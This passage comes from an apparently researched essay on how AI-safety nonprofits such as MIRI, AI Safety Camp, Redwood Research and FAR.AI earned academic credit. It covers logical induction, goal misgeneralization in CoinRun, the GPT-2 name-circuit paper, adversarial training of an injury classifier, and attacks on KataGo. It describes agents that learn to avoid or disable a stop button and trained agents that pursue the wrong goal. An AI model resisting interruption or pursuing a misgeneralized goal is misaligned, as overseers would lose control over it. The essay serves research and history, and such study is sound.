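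He lost because of logical induction, the result that had been too new for the outside reviewers. It grew out of the two papers they had liked least. "Inductive Coherence" shows how to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 100%. "Asymptotic Convergence" shows how to learn from patterns. For example, after seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should consider a 5 and a 3 equally likely at some distant position, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread. The obvious methods for doing these two things conflicted. Logical induction does both by treating probabilities as prices in a market, where programs trade shares that pay out if a mathematical statement proves true. The prices count as reasonable if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking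 only a limited amount.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It attributed the decision largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety, and both the field at large and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research.

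The new grant was $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had refused the year before. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. Shulman chose MIRI to receive Lewis's $1,000.

The bet was about a funder's opinion, not academics' opinions. One respected outsider had changed the case for a multimillion-dollar grant, so MIRI clearly gained from recognition by the wider field. But the outsider was a reviewer, not a co-author, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether the reviewer worked at a university. MIRI had issued "Logical Induction" as its own working paper, so the result that most improved its standing with this funder did not benefit from a university's name on the title page. Bensinger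 had said in late 2016 that MIRI was submitting the work to journals, and a shorter version passed peer review at a conference on reasoning about knowledge in 2017.

### A paper that both Oxford and MIRI claimed

The grain of truth paper appeared in 2016 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a respected peer-reviewed venue smaller than the three main conferences. "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, appeared there the same year.

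Orseau and Armstrong considered a robot that learns from rewards and has a red button that a person can press to stop it. If interruptions reduce the robot's rewards, it may learn to avoid them, perhaps by disabling the button. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Orseau and Armstrong defined what it means for an agent to be safely interruptible, showed that some kinds of agent already are, and showed how to modify others. Whether an agent needs modifying depends on how it learns. A method called Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best actions afterwards, so occasional interruptions do not distort its estimates. Another method, Sarsa, learns from what the agent actually did next, interruptions included, so it needs a small correction.

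Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was also a research associate at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced a paper he co-wrote, introduced him as a MIRI research associate. The Future of Humanity Institute called the paper its collaboration with DeepMind. MIRI's June newsletter (2016) listed both of Armstrong's affiliations, but its fundraising appeal that autumn counted the paper among the publications of its "research fellows and associates". Lewis objected to giving MIRI much credit for the paper because he understood that Oxford provided most of Armstrong's support.

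These descriptions were all true, but they were based on different things, such as who paid for Armstrong's time, where he did the work, and which community his ideas came from. Fractional counting splits the credit for a paper equally among its authors, then splits each author's share equally among their institutions. Oxford would get half the credit for this paper if Armstrong listed only Oxford, and a quarter if he also listed MIRI.

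The Future of Humanity Institute could also present the grain of truth paper as partly its own because it described Leike as a research associate, while MIRI claimed the paper through Taylor and Fallenstein. Both institutions could therefore report both UAI papers to donors as successes, and anyone who combined their lists would count each paper twice.

The two papers show that researchers around MIRI could get work into a selective conference when they had collaborators at DeepMind and universities, but they don't show that MIRI needed those collaborators. Orseau and Leike both specialized in the theory of learning agents, and MIRI's staff wrote no comparable paper on either topic on their own.

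MIRI could also influence academic research through events. It sponsored local workshops and discussion groups under the name MIRIx. Its June 2016 newsletter mentions a paper, based on results from one of them, by the research group of Marcus Hutter, a professor at the Australian National University. One academic who visited the Cambridge group reported that most of its members were capable people with ordinary academic backgrounds, attracted by the work itself. If that impression was right, MIRI was drawing university researchers to its questions without appearing in any author list.

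### Two papers on the same decision theory

Lewis had complained that MIRI's earlier "blockbuster result" in decision theory had "thus far underwhelmed". Soares replied that MIRI's approach had interested professional decision theorists at a 2015 conference in Cambridge and promised more soon. In 2017 he and Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher, released the preprint "Cheating Death in Damascus".

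The title refers to an old puzzle. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. Under causal decision theory, one of the standard accounts of rational choice, he should pick the action with the best effects while treating Death's location as fixed. If he leans toward staying, he has reason to think Death is in Damascus, so he should flee. But once he leans toward fleeing, he should stay, so the theory never gives him a stable answer.

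Levinstein and Soares defended an alternative called functional decision theory. On this view, the man should ask which output of his decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, given that an accurate predictor has in effect worked through the same procedure. Death will be wherever he goes, so he has no reason to travel. The approach matters more in puzzles where a predictor rewards certain choices, because someone who follows it can do better than someone who follows causal decision theory.

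*The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, published the paper in 2020. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had also written a longer paper on the theory without an academic co-author. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the longer paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revision.

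This comes closer to a fair test than anything in the 2016 review, since the theory was the same and Soares worked on both papers. It suggests that a professional philosopher can help an idea like this through peer review, perhaps by connecting it to debates that referees know. But this is only one pair of papers, and they differed in length and argument and probably had different referees. Levinstein also chose to work on one and not the other. The successful paper took about three years from preprint to journal, so MIRI's complaint about the pace of academic publishing applied even to it.

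### Unpublished research and the turn to policy

By the time that article appeared, MIRI had largely stopped trying to publish. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most results from its new research directions private by default. It worried that some insights might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and it wanted its researchers to be free to think without justifying each step to outsiders. Exceptions included *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that Scott Garrabrant of MIRI co-authored.

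The policy removed most opportunities for joint papers, because an academic gains little professionally from work that nobody may read. It also made another review like that of 2016 much harder. Open Philanthropy (2019) still added $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019, this time on the recommendation of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support. MIRI still planned internships and workshops for computer scientists, so it had not cut itself off from universities.

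At the end of 2020, MIRI said that its private research had largely fallen short of its hopes. In 2023 it turned to public warnings and policy, so it had less need for academic co-authors. Counting MIRI's joint papers by year would not show when these changes happened, because "Cheating Death in Damascus" would be counted under 2020, two years after MIRI had turned to private research.

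## The goal misgeneralization paper, from AI Safety Camp to Cambridge

One exception to MIRI's policy of private research was a 2019 paper about a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated in a trained system. In 2021, a few researchers who had met through AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run training program, demonstrated it. Their paper on goal misgeneralization appeared in 2022 at ICML, one of the three main machine learning conferences, with David Krueger of Cambridge as last author. Krueger joined after the first version was public, so comparing the versions gives some idea of what he added.

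### A trained system with the wrong goal

A learning algorithm sets the numbers inside a neural network by searching for values that score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls this algorithm the base optimizer. Most trained networks do not search for anything themselves. A network that labels photographs, for instance, only turns an image into a label. But training might also produce a mesa-optimizer, the paper's term for a network that runs its own search for ways to reach some objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making that objective match the intended one, since a developer could choose a good training objective and still get a system that pursues something else.

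The usual analogy for goal misgeneralization is with evolution. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but most people care less about how many descendants they have than about things that tended to go along with having them, such as food or love. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were already discussing related worries online in 2016.

Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant wrote the 2019 paper and released it as a preprint. Between them, they had ties to MIRI and Oxford. Researchers who built on the paper were still citing the preprint in January 2023, so it had apparently not passed peer review by then. Many people who already worried about alignment read it, but it offered other machine learning researchers only an argument, with no experiment.

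### The team from AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp brings newcomers together online to form teams, agree on a research proposal and try it out. Its organizers have worked for little or no pay, and said they received no income for running the ninth edition, which had 150 participants. The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026.

The fifth AI Safety Camp, in 2021, lasted four months and had six teams. Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau formed one of them, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. They wanted to show a trained agent that kept its skills in a new setting but used them to pursue the wrong goal. They called this an objective robustness failure and defined it more broadly than mesa-optimization, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without running an internal search. Their experiments therefore do not show that mesa-optimizers exist.

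Lee Sharkey was on a different team, which was trying to work out what individual neurons do in an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. He suggested that Koch and Langosco's project use Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun, and came up with the CoinRun demonstration. Two of the other experiments came from forum posts, one by Hubinger and one by Matthew Barnett.

The final paper thanks the camp's organizers for bringing its authors together. The camp and Open Philanthropy both gave some funding. But Koch and Langosco had each thought of the basic idea independently, so one of them might have carried it out anyway, though perhaps without Sharkey's game.

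### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen.

During training, the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves and had to learn to jump and dodge. The team then tested it on levels where the coin was in other places the agent could reach.

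The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. The agent could not have learned which of the two its trainers meant from more practice on the same kind of level.

When the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went past it far less often. The team also estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it and only ran into it by accident. Agents trained only with the coin at the far right missed it somewhat less often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

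An agent of this kind has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the game. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, but the actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, neither of which was the intended goal.

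The other experiments make it less likely that the result is a quirk of one game:

- In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, although "correct" is a matter of opinion here, since nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape mattered.
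- An agent that earned rewards for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce, went on collecting keys it didn't need when they became plentiful.

Each training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics chip, so a few students could do the project without a company or a nonprofit's engineers.

### From the 2021 preprint to the final version

| | First preprint, 2021 | ICML, 2022 | Final preprint, January 2023 |
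|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning" | "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" | Same as at ICML |
| Authors | Koch, Langosco, Pfau, Le, Sharkey | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Krueger | The ICML authors and Laurent Orseau |
| What it means for an agent to have a goal | An informal account | A formal definition | A formal definition, with a test of it |
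| Main experiments | CoinRun, two mazes, keys and chests | The same four environments, with new tests | The same, plus a test on a simple grid |

The new name came from Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had advised the team alongside Hubinger. Shah was preparing his own paper on the problem, and the team adopted his term so that the field would not have two names for it. The term also helped distinguish the problem from reward misspecification, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing.

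According to the final version, Krueger became involved after the original preprint. He proposed the formal definition and one new experiment, and made "major contributions to the writing and presentation". In that experiment, the cheese could appear anywhere in a region in the top right of the maze, and the team gradually enlarged that region. The agent still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This makes the 2% result from CoinRun look less reassuring, because in the maze a small amount of variety did not fix the problem.

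Krueger's definition makes use of earlier work by Orseau, the DeepMind researcher who wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents" with Stuart Armstrong. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, *τ*. On one, the agent is pursuing a goal. Each possible reward function *R* gets a prior probability *η*(*R*), and the probability of the path is an average over all of them:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

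Under the other explanation, the agent is a "device" that reacts to what it observes by following a rule, without any goal. A similar average over possible rules gives *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*). If an agent earns little reward in the new setting, and its paths are on average more probable under the first explanation than the second, its goal has misgeneralized. If they are more probable under the second, the agent has simply lost its skills.

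Orseau tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. One set of paths went reliably to where the goal used to be, and the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced them. Another set imitated an agent that had memorised a single route and wandered at random when it started anywhere else. The formula gave a probability of only about 0.07 for these. It therefore distinguished two kinds of failure that would both get a low score.

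This is a fairly easy test, because the team constructed the paths by rule instead of taking them from trained agents. Langosco and colleagues also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Much as in 2021, the argument that the CoinRun agent has a goal depends on its observed behaviour.

### Whether Krueger's involvement helped at ICML

Krueger's status as a professor probably did little to sway ICML's reviewers. The review was double-blind, and a reviewer who looked up the 2021 preprint would have seen Krueger's name only if the team had already added it.

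Krueger's work on the paper is a more plausible explanation. He had published on out-of-distribution generalization, the study of how systems perform in situations unlike their training. The paper presents goal misgeneralization as a neglected problem within that subject, rather than mainly as a concern of people worried about advanced AI. This kind of help is still visible under double-blind review, which hides authors' names. Benjamin Levinstein may have helped MIRI's decision theory in a similar way.

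It is hard to say how much the formal definition mattered. Langosco and Sharkey had presented the earlier paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, at an ICML workshop in 2021, and the abstract on ICML's 2022 record is close to the workshop version. Both offer the first explicit demonstrations and a partial account of the causes, but neither mentions a formal definition, as the abstract in the published paper does. ICML's website may have kept the abstract from the original submission, in which case the definition was not yet a selling point when the reviewers read the paper. Orseau's test of the definition almost certainly came too late to influence them, since he joined after ICML's deadline for adding authors.

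Other people improved the paper too. In 2021 the team had followed the critic's estimates through a single run of the game. The analysis of 950 images and the permeable wall came later. According to the contributions statement, Sharkey conceived and ran these experiments with help from Langosco. Shah came up with the better name. The team also had most of a year to revise, which would probably have improved the paper no matter who joined.

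The paper was promising before Krueger arrived. The workshop had accepted it, though workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, and Shah had welcomed the experiments in his newsletter. Krueger's interest in generalization gave him good reason to pick this project, so there may be a selection effect here too, and the paper might have reached a main conference without him.

A record of earlier rejections would help settle the matter. The camp was at one point waiting to see whether NeurIPS would publish the paper, which suggests that the team submitted it there in 2021. It did not appear at NeurIPS, but the reason is not public, and neither are ICML's 2022 reviews. Even a rejection followed by an acceptance would not isolate Krueger's effect, because the experiments, the name and the text had also changed. Most likely, the paper succeeded because it improved, and Krueger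 was one of several people who improved it. Nothing he is known to have done required a university post, though he may have gained the skills and the time through one.

### A paper with no nonprofit on its title page

Langosco and Krueger listed Cambridge as their affiliation, Sharkey listed the University of Tübingen, Pfau listed the University of Edinburgh, and Koch listed no institution. Fractional counting would give Cambridge two fifths of the credit for the ICML version, Tübingen and Edinburgh a fifth each, and AI Safety Camp none. Koch's fifth would be unassigned. Cambridge's Machine Learning Group includes the paper among Langosco's publications.

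The paper therefore does not count as a joint paper, although its central idea came partly from people at MIRI and its authors met through a program outside any university. Other help from nonprofits appears only in the acknowledgements, which list Adam Gleave, who later founded FAR.AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who later ran CAIS, as having commented on drafts. A database would record the paper only as a collaboration between three universities on a reinforcement learning problem.

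### Later work on the problem

Shah published his own paper later, in October 2022, with six others, including Ramana Kumar, who had worked on the HOL paper with MIRI while at Cambridge. They gave examples from several other kinds of deep learning system and described how the same failure might become catastrophic in a much more capable one. By then the term had spread beyond the group that met through the camp.

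CoinRun became a test for proposed solutions. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with a method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") generalized correctly and went for the coin. The agent trained first on levels with the coin at the right, then on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about rewards. This is easier than the original problem, in which agents never saw the new levels before the test. It may still be realistic, since a system in use can often observe its new surroundings before it gets feedback on its performance.

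The same paper also re-examined the standard agent, which did 3.63% better than a baseline on the new levels. The agent may have reached more coins by accident because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, so the improvement is not clear evidence that it pursued the coin.

Krueger's group kept working on the problem, again with someone from a fellowship program. ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* lists Karim Abdel Sadek, a master's student in Amsterdam who was interning at KASL, Krueger's laboratory. His project aimed to reduce goal misgeneralization by having a program choose training levels based on the agent's "regret", which is how far its score falls short of the best possible score. An agent that always runs right would have high regret on a level where the coin is somewhere else. In principle, the program would then give it more such levels, so the trainers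 would not have to guess which variation the agent needed.

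## Redwood Research and UC Berkeley on the inner workings of GPT-2

The goal misgeneralization paper drew on nonprofits' ideas and help but credited only universities. By contrast, the title page of a well-known paper from Redwood Research gives almost all the credit to Redwood, although its last author, Jacob Steinhardt, is a Berkeley professor. The paper explains how the language model GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence.

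### People who worked at both

Redwood started in 2021 with few senior machine learning researchers, and Steinhardt advised it part-time while running a research group at UC Berkeley. Steinhardt has since co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. LawZero's biographical page *Jacob Steinhardt* describes Steinhardt as chief executive of Transluce and as still running the Berkeley group.

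Lawrence Chan was a doctoral student at Berkeley and worked at Redwood on adversarial training and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. MATS's *Lawrence Chan* lists Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell as Chan's advisers, and METR's *Lawrence Chan* mentions two Berkeley laboratories, CHAI and InterACT. Chan was not in Steinhardt's group, so Redwood's connection to Berkeley ran through several research groups. Chan later moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and joined the board of FAR.AI, another nonprofit.

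### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Most people would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, also gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find which parts of the model are responsible. They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. They generated examples by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

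A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the score for the wrong name from the score for the right one. This "logit difference" averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49% because the model also gave a lot of probability to words that were neither name.

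GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that moves information between words. At each word, it computes how much weight to give that word and each earlier one, then copies information mostly from the words with the most weight. A circuit is a set of components and connections responsible for a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit made of attention heads.

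They worked backwards from the model's answer, using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence, but along one route, such as from a certain head to the output, they substituted the signal that head produced for a similar sentence with three different names. No name is repeated in that similar sentence, so the substituted signal contains no clue to the right answer. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route mattered.

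Three heads in the last few layers had a large positive effect on the answer. They gave most of their weight to "Mary" and seemed to copy whichever name they attended to. To check this, the team calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these three "name mover heads". Two other heads made the right name less likely, perhaps because hedging reduces the model's loss when it is wrong.

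The team then investigated why the name movers attended to Mary and not John. Using path patching, they found four heads in the middle layers that steered the name movers away from John. When the team patched these four heads, the name movers gave more weight to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads got their information from earlier heads, which detect that "John" has occurred before. Those earlier heads mainly passed on the position of the first "John", not the name. Changing the position information caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the four middle heads, while changing the name but keeping its position caused less than 8%.

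The model therefore finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. The complete circuit has 26 heads, eight of which are backups. The team discovered the backups by accident when it disabled all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over their job.

### Three tests of the circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages taken from the sentences with three different names. An earlier version of the work mistakenly used averages from the original sentences. Those averages no longer contained information about which name occurred twice, but they still contained the information that some name did, so disabling the heads that detect repetition seemed to do very little.

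Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average logit difference when only the parts in brackets are working. The three tests use these quantities, where *K* is any set of heads in the circuit and *v* is a single head:

$$\text{faithfulness: } |F(M)-F(C)|$$

$$\text{completeness: } |F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

$$\text{minimality: } |F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

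A faithful circuit does the task about as well as the whole model, so the gap between their logit differences should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so a circuit can do very well on this test and still leave out much of what the model uses for the task.

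The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should hurt their performance equally. There were too many sets of heads to try them all, so the team tested a selection. When they removed random sets or whole categories of heads, the gap in performance between circuit and model was small for the 26-head circuit and large for the smaller circuit. But a search that picked heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the effect the circuit was supposed to explain. The 26-head circuit was therefore incomplete by the paper's own test, and on this search it did little better than the smaller one.

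A circuit is minimal if removing any one head affects its performance, at least after certain other heads have been removed. Removing each of the 26 heads in this way changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, so all of them contributed, though some contributed very little.

The team also used the circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. If the model rules out whichever name occurs twice, an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" should lead it to the wrong name. With such a sentence in the middle, the model preferred John 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found this trick without knowing about the circuit. The result is still good evidence that repetition matters, but weaker evidence for the exact list of heads.

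### Credit and peer review

All five authors (Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Steinhardt) listed Redwood, and Steinhardt also listed UC Berkeley. Fractional counting would give Redwood nine tenths of the credit and Berkeley one tenth. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda described the paper as "from Redwood Research" and praised it as an example of rigorously reverse engineering real models.

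The main text has no statement of who did what. Conmy has said that Variengien found the misleading sentences, but little is public about Steinhardt's part. Steinhardt was also last author of Neel Nanda's paper on how a small network learns modular arithmetic, which appeared at ICLR in the same year. Steinhardt joined that project after Nanda had done the core research, and helped distil the results and write them up. If Steinhardt did something similar for Redwood, it was the kind of help that Krueger thought safety researchers outside academia lacked. But Steinhardt was also a Redwood adviser, and may have been involved much earlier in this case.

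ICLR accepted the paper in 2023, but reviewers thought it overstated several claims and said too little about its limitations, and the chairs asked for substantial rewriting. One reviewer pointed out that the paper defined its task wrongly by implying that the model should answer "Mary", when the experiments only measured whether "Mary" scored higher than "John". The reviewer also questioned the use of averages, because a circuit might give too high a logit difference for one sentence and too low a one for the next, and the average would hide both errors. This criticism was sound, since the circuit does much worse when each sentence's error counts separately.

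A researcher who helped the team answer the reviews came away with a better opinion of academic peer review, but one admirer of the paper found it hard to read and suspected that the effort to satisfy reviewers was partly to blame. The reviewers were anonymous, and Redwood could have received their criticism by submitting the paper without a Berkeley co-author.

It is hard to tell what the reviews changed. The abstract on ICLR's page for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the number of heads as 28 and describes the task as one that "requires logical reasoning", as does the abstract of an earlier workshop version. The preprint gives the number as 26 and omits the phrase. The team may have made both changes to satisfy reviewers or on its own initiative.

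### Causal scrubbing

Redwood's researchers wanted a stricter test than faithfulness, and they developed one from the problems they had met with GPT-2. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the test, which treats an explanation as a claim about which information matters at each point in a network. Any other information should be replaceable. For example, an explanation might be that a certain head only passes on the position of the first "John". A tester can then replace that head's output with its output for a sentence about different people in a different place, as long as the repeated name is in the same position. If the explanation is right, the model should do as well as before. The tester makes all the replacements that the explanation allows and measures how much of the behaviour survives.

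Variengien later applied this test to the circuit in GPT-2. When the explanation specified only which heads mattered and how they connected, the model kept about 50% of its logit difference. With a more detailed explanation, it kept only 22%. Both figures varied greatly from sentence to sentence, but both are far below 87%. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

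Redwood regarded causal scrubbing as more significant than the GPT-2 paper, but published it as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. A journal would have been much slower. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), whose authors mostly work at Stanford, offers a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated network. It was submitted in January 2023 and came out in May 2025, long after Redwood had moved on to other research.

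### Redwood's paper on adversarial training

Redwood had already had a paper accepted at the main NeurIPS conference without a professor among its authors. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is about how to make a system avoid even a single serious failure. The team used stories in which someone gets hurt as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Given three sentences of a story, one model generated a fourth, and a second model, the classifier, rejected it if it might describe an injury.

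The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples. They then began adversarial training, looking for injuries that the classifier missed and training it on those. Contractors wrote some by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. For the last round, Redwood built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. With this tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes.

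Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories: the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in the test set. They missed so few because the team had set them to reject anything remotely suspicious, including about a quarter of harmless sentences. Redwood had hoped for a system that would never, as far as anyone could tell, describe an injury, and the result fell well short of that.

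Critics said specialists could have predicted this, since hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to make image classifiers robust. Steinhardt disagreed, because people give the same warning about ambitious projects that go on to succeed, but he thought Redwood should have begun with a simpler task. This is at least an argument for experienced advisers, but it has little to do with getting papers accepted, since NeurIPS accepted this one.

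The paper lists all twelve authors under Redwood Research, which paid for the work. Chan was the only one with a university post, and the footnote to Chan's name reads "UC Berkeley. Work done at Redwood Research." That affiliation technically makes this a joint paper. A database could give Berkeley a twelfth of the credit, a twenty-fourth, or none, depending on its rules for such footnotes.

### Comparing the three projects

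| | GPT-2 circuit | Causal scrubbing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it appeared | ICLR 2023 | Alignment Forum | NeurIPS 2022 |
| Number of authors | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Berkeley researchers among them | Steinhardt, a professor | Chan, a doctoral student | Chan, a doctoral student |
| Conference peer review | Yes | No | Yes |

The circuit paper and causal scrubbing came from Redwood at about the same time, and only the circuit paper had a professor as an author. But both had an author from Berkeley, so comparing them doesn't show what Redwood would have done without the university. The circuit is a concrete finding that others can teach, copy and criticize, whereas causal scrubbing is a method that takes some effort to apply. Redwood also posted causal scrubbing on a forum, so reviewers never decided whether to accept it.

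Citation counts have the same problem. The circuit paper received more than 100 citations in its first 14 months. Causal scrubbing is spread over several posts that people may cite separately or only link to, so a lower count would not prove that fewer researchers used it. And if the circuit paper got more citations, the cause could be Steinhardt's involvement, publication at ICLR, or the memorable example sentence about Mary and John.

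The adversarial training paper is more informative because it shows that Redwood could get through peer review at a main conference without a professor. Steinhardt may still have made a difference to the other paper, which was on a different subject and had different reviewers.

### Where the circuit stands now

Later researchers have mostly treated the circuit as a useful but imperfect approximation. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little agreement on how to carry out activation patching, the family of techniques that includes the path patching used to find the circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (NeurIPS 2024) turned criteria like Redwood's into statistical tests, applied them to several published circuits, and concluded that these circuits could be a good deal better. In two of them, for example,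 removing 20% of the connections hardly changed how well the circuit matched the model.

Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because so much earlier work exists for comparison, and reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of the sentences right. That is well below Redwood's 99.3%, probably because the newer paper counts an answer as right only if the correct name scores higher than every other word, not just the wrong name. If so, the ICLR reviewer's complaint about the definition was substantive.

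The circuit is now so familiar that it is a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the main types of head and what each does, apparently from memory. A system that gives the right answer may therefore not have discovered anything. GPT-5 also attributes the work to Anthropic, which had no author on the original paper. Liang (2026), in slides also titled *Interpretability in the Wild*, correctly credits Redwood and UC Berkeley, but tells a reading group that the paper "fully reverse-engineers" the behaviour, although the paper's own completeness test had ruled that out.

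Several of the people involved have moved to other institutions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Conmy at Google DeepMind. It lists two of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, at the nonprofits FAR.AI and Apollo Research respectively.

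## FAR.AI, Berkeley and MIT on defeating superhuman Go programs

FAR.AI's link to Berkeley was its co-founder, Adam Gleave. Stuart Russell supervised Gleave's Berkeley doctorate, according to FAR.AI's profile *Adam Gleave*. Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave* adds that Gleave belonged to CHAI and had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy. Russell later co-wrote FAR.AI's best-known paper, the first version of which a conference rejected. The paper shows how a weak program can beat a superhuman one at the board game Go.

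### How FAR.AI works with academics

FAR.AI does most of its research in-house, but *What's New at FAR.AI* says it often collaborates with outside researchers who share its interests. It lets partner organizations use its computing cluster, and it runs workshops where academics can find collaborators. About 140 machine learning researchers attended one in New Orleans just before NeurIPS in 2023. That year FAR.AI also worked with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation on a meeting of leading AI scientists, which Russell and three others convened.

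By December 2023, FAR.AI counted 13 papers in peer-reviewed venues such as ICML and EMNLP, a conference on language processing. It was 17 months old and had five technical staff, so outside co-authors probably did much of the work, and some projects may have begun before FAR.AI did. The total has since risen, but FAR.AI's current home page doesn't give a newer figure. Its later work includes a 2024 paper on defending Go programs.

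### Training a program to beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more of it than their opponent. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program by David Wu, is far stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then simulates how the game might continue. The number of simulated moves, called visits, measures how much KataGo searches.

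KataGo learned by playing against itself, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. They could show KataGo's network any position and see which moves it would probably play, but they did not use the numbers inside it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's.

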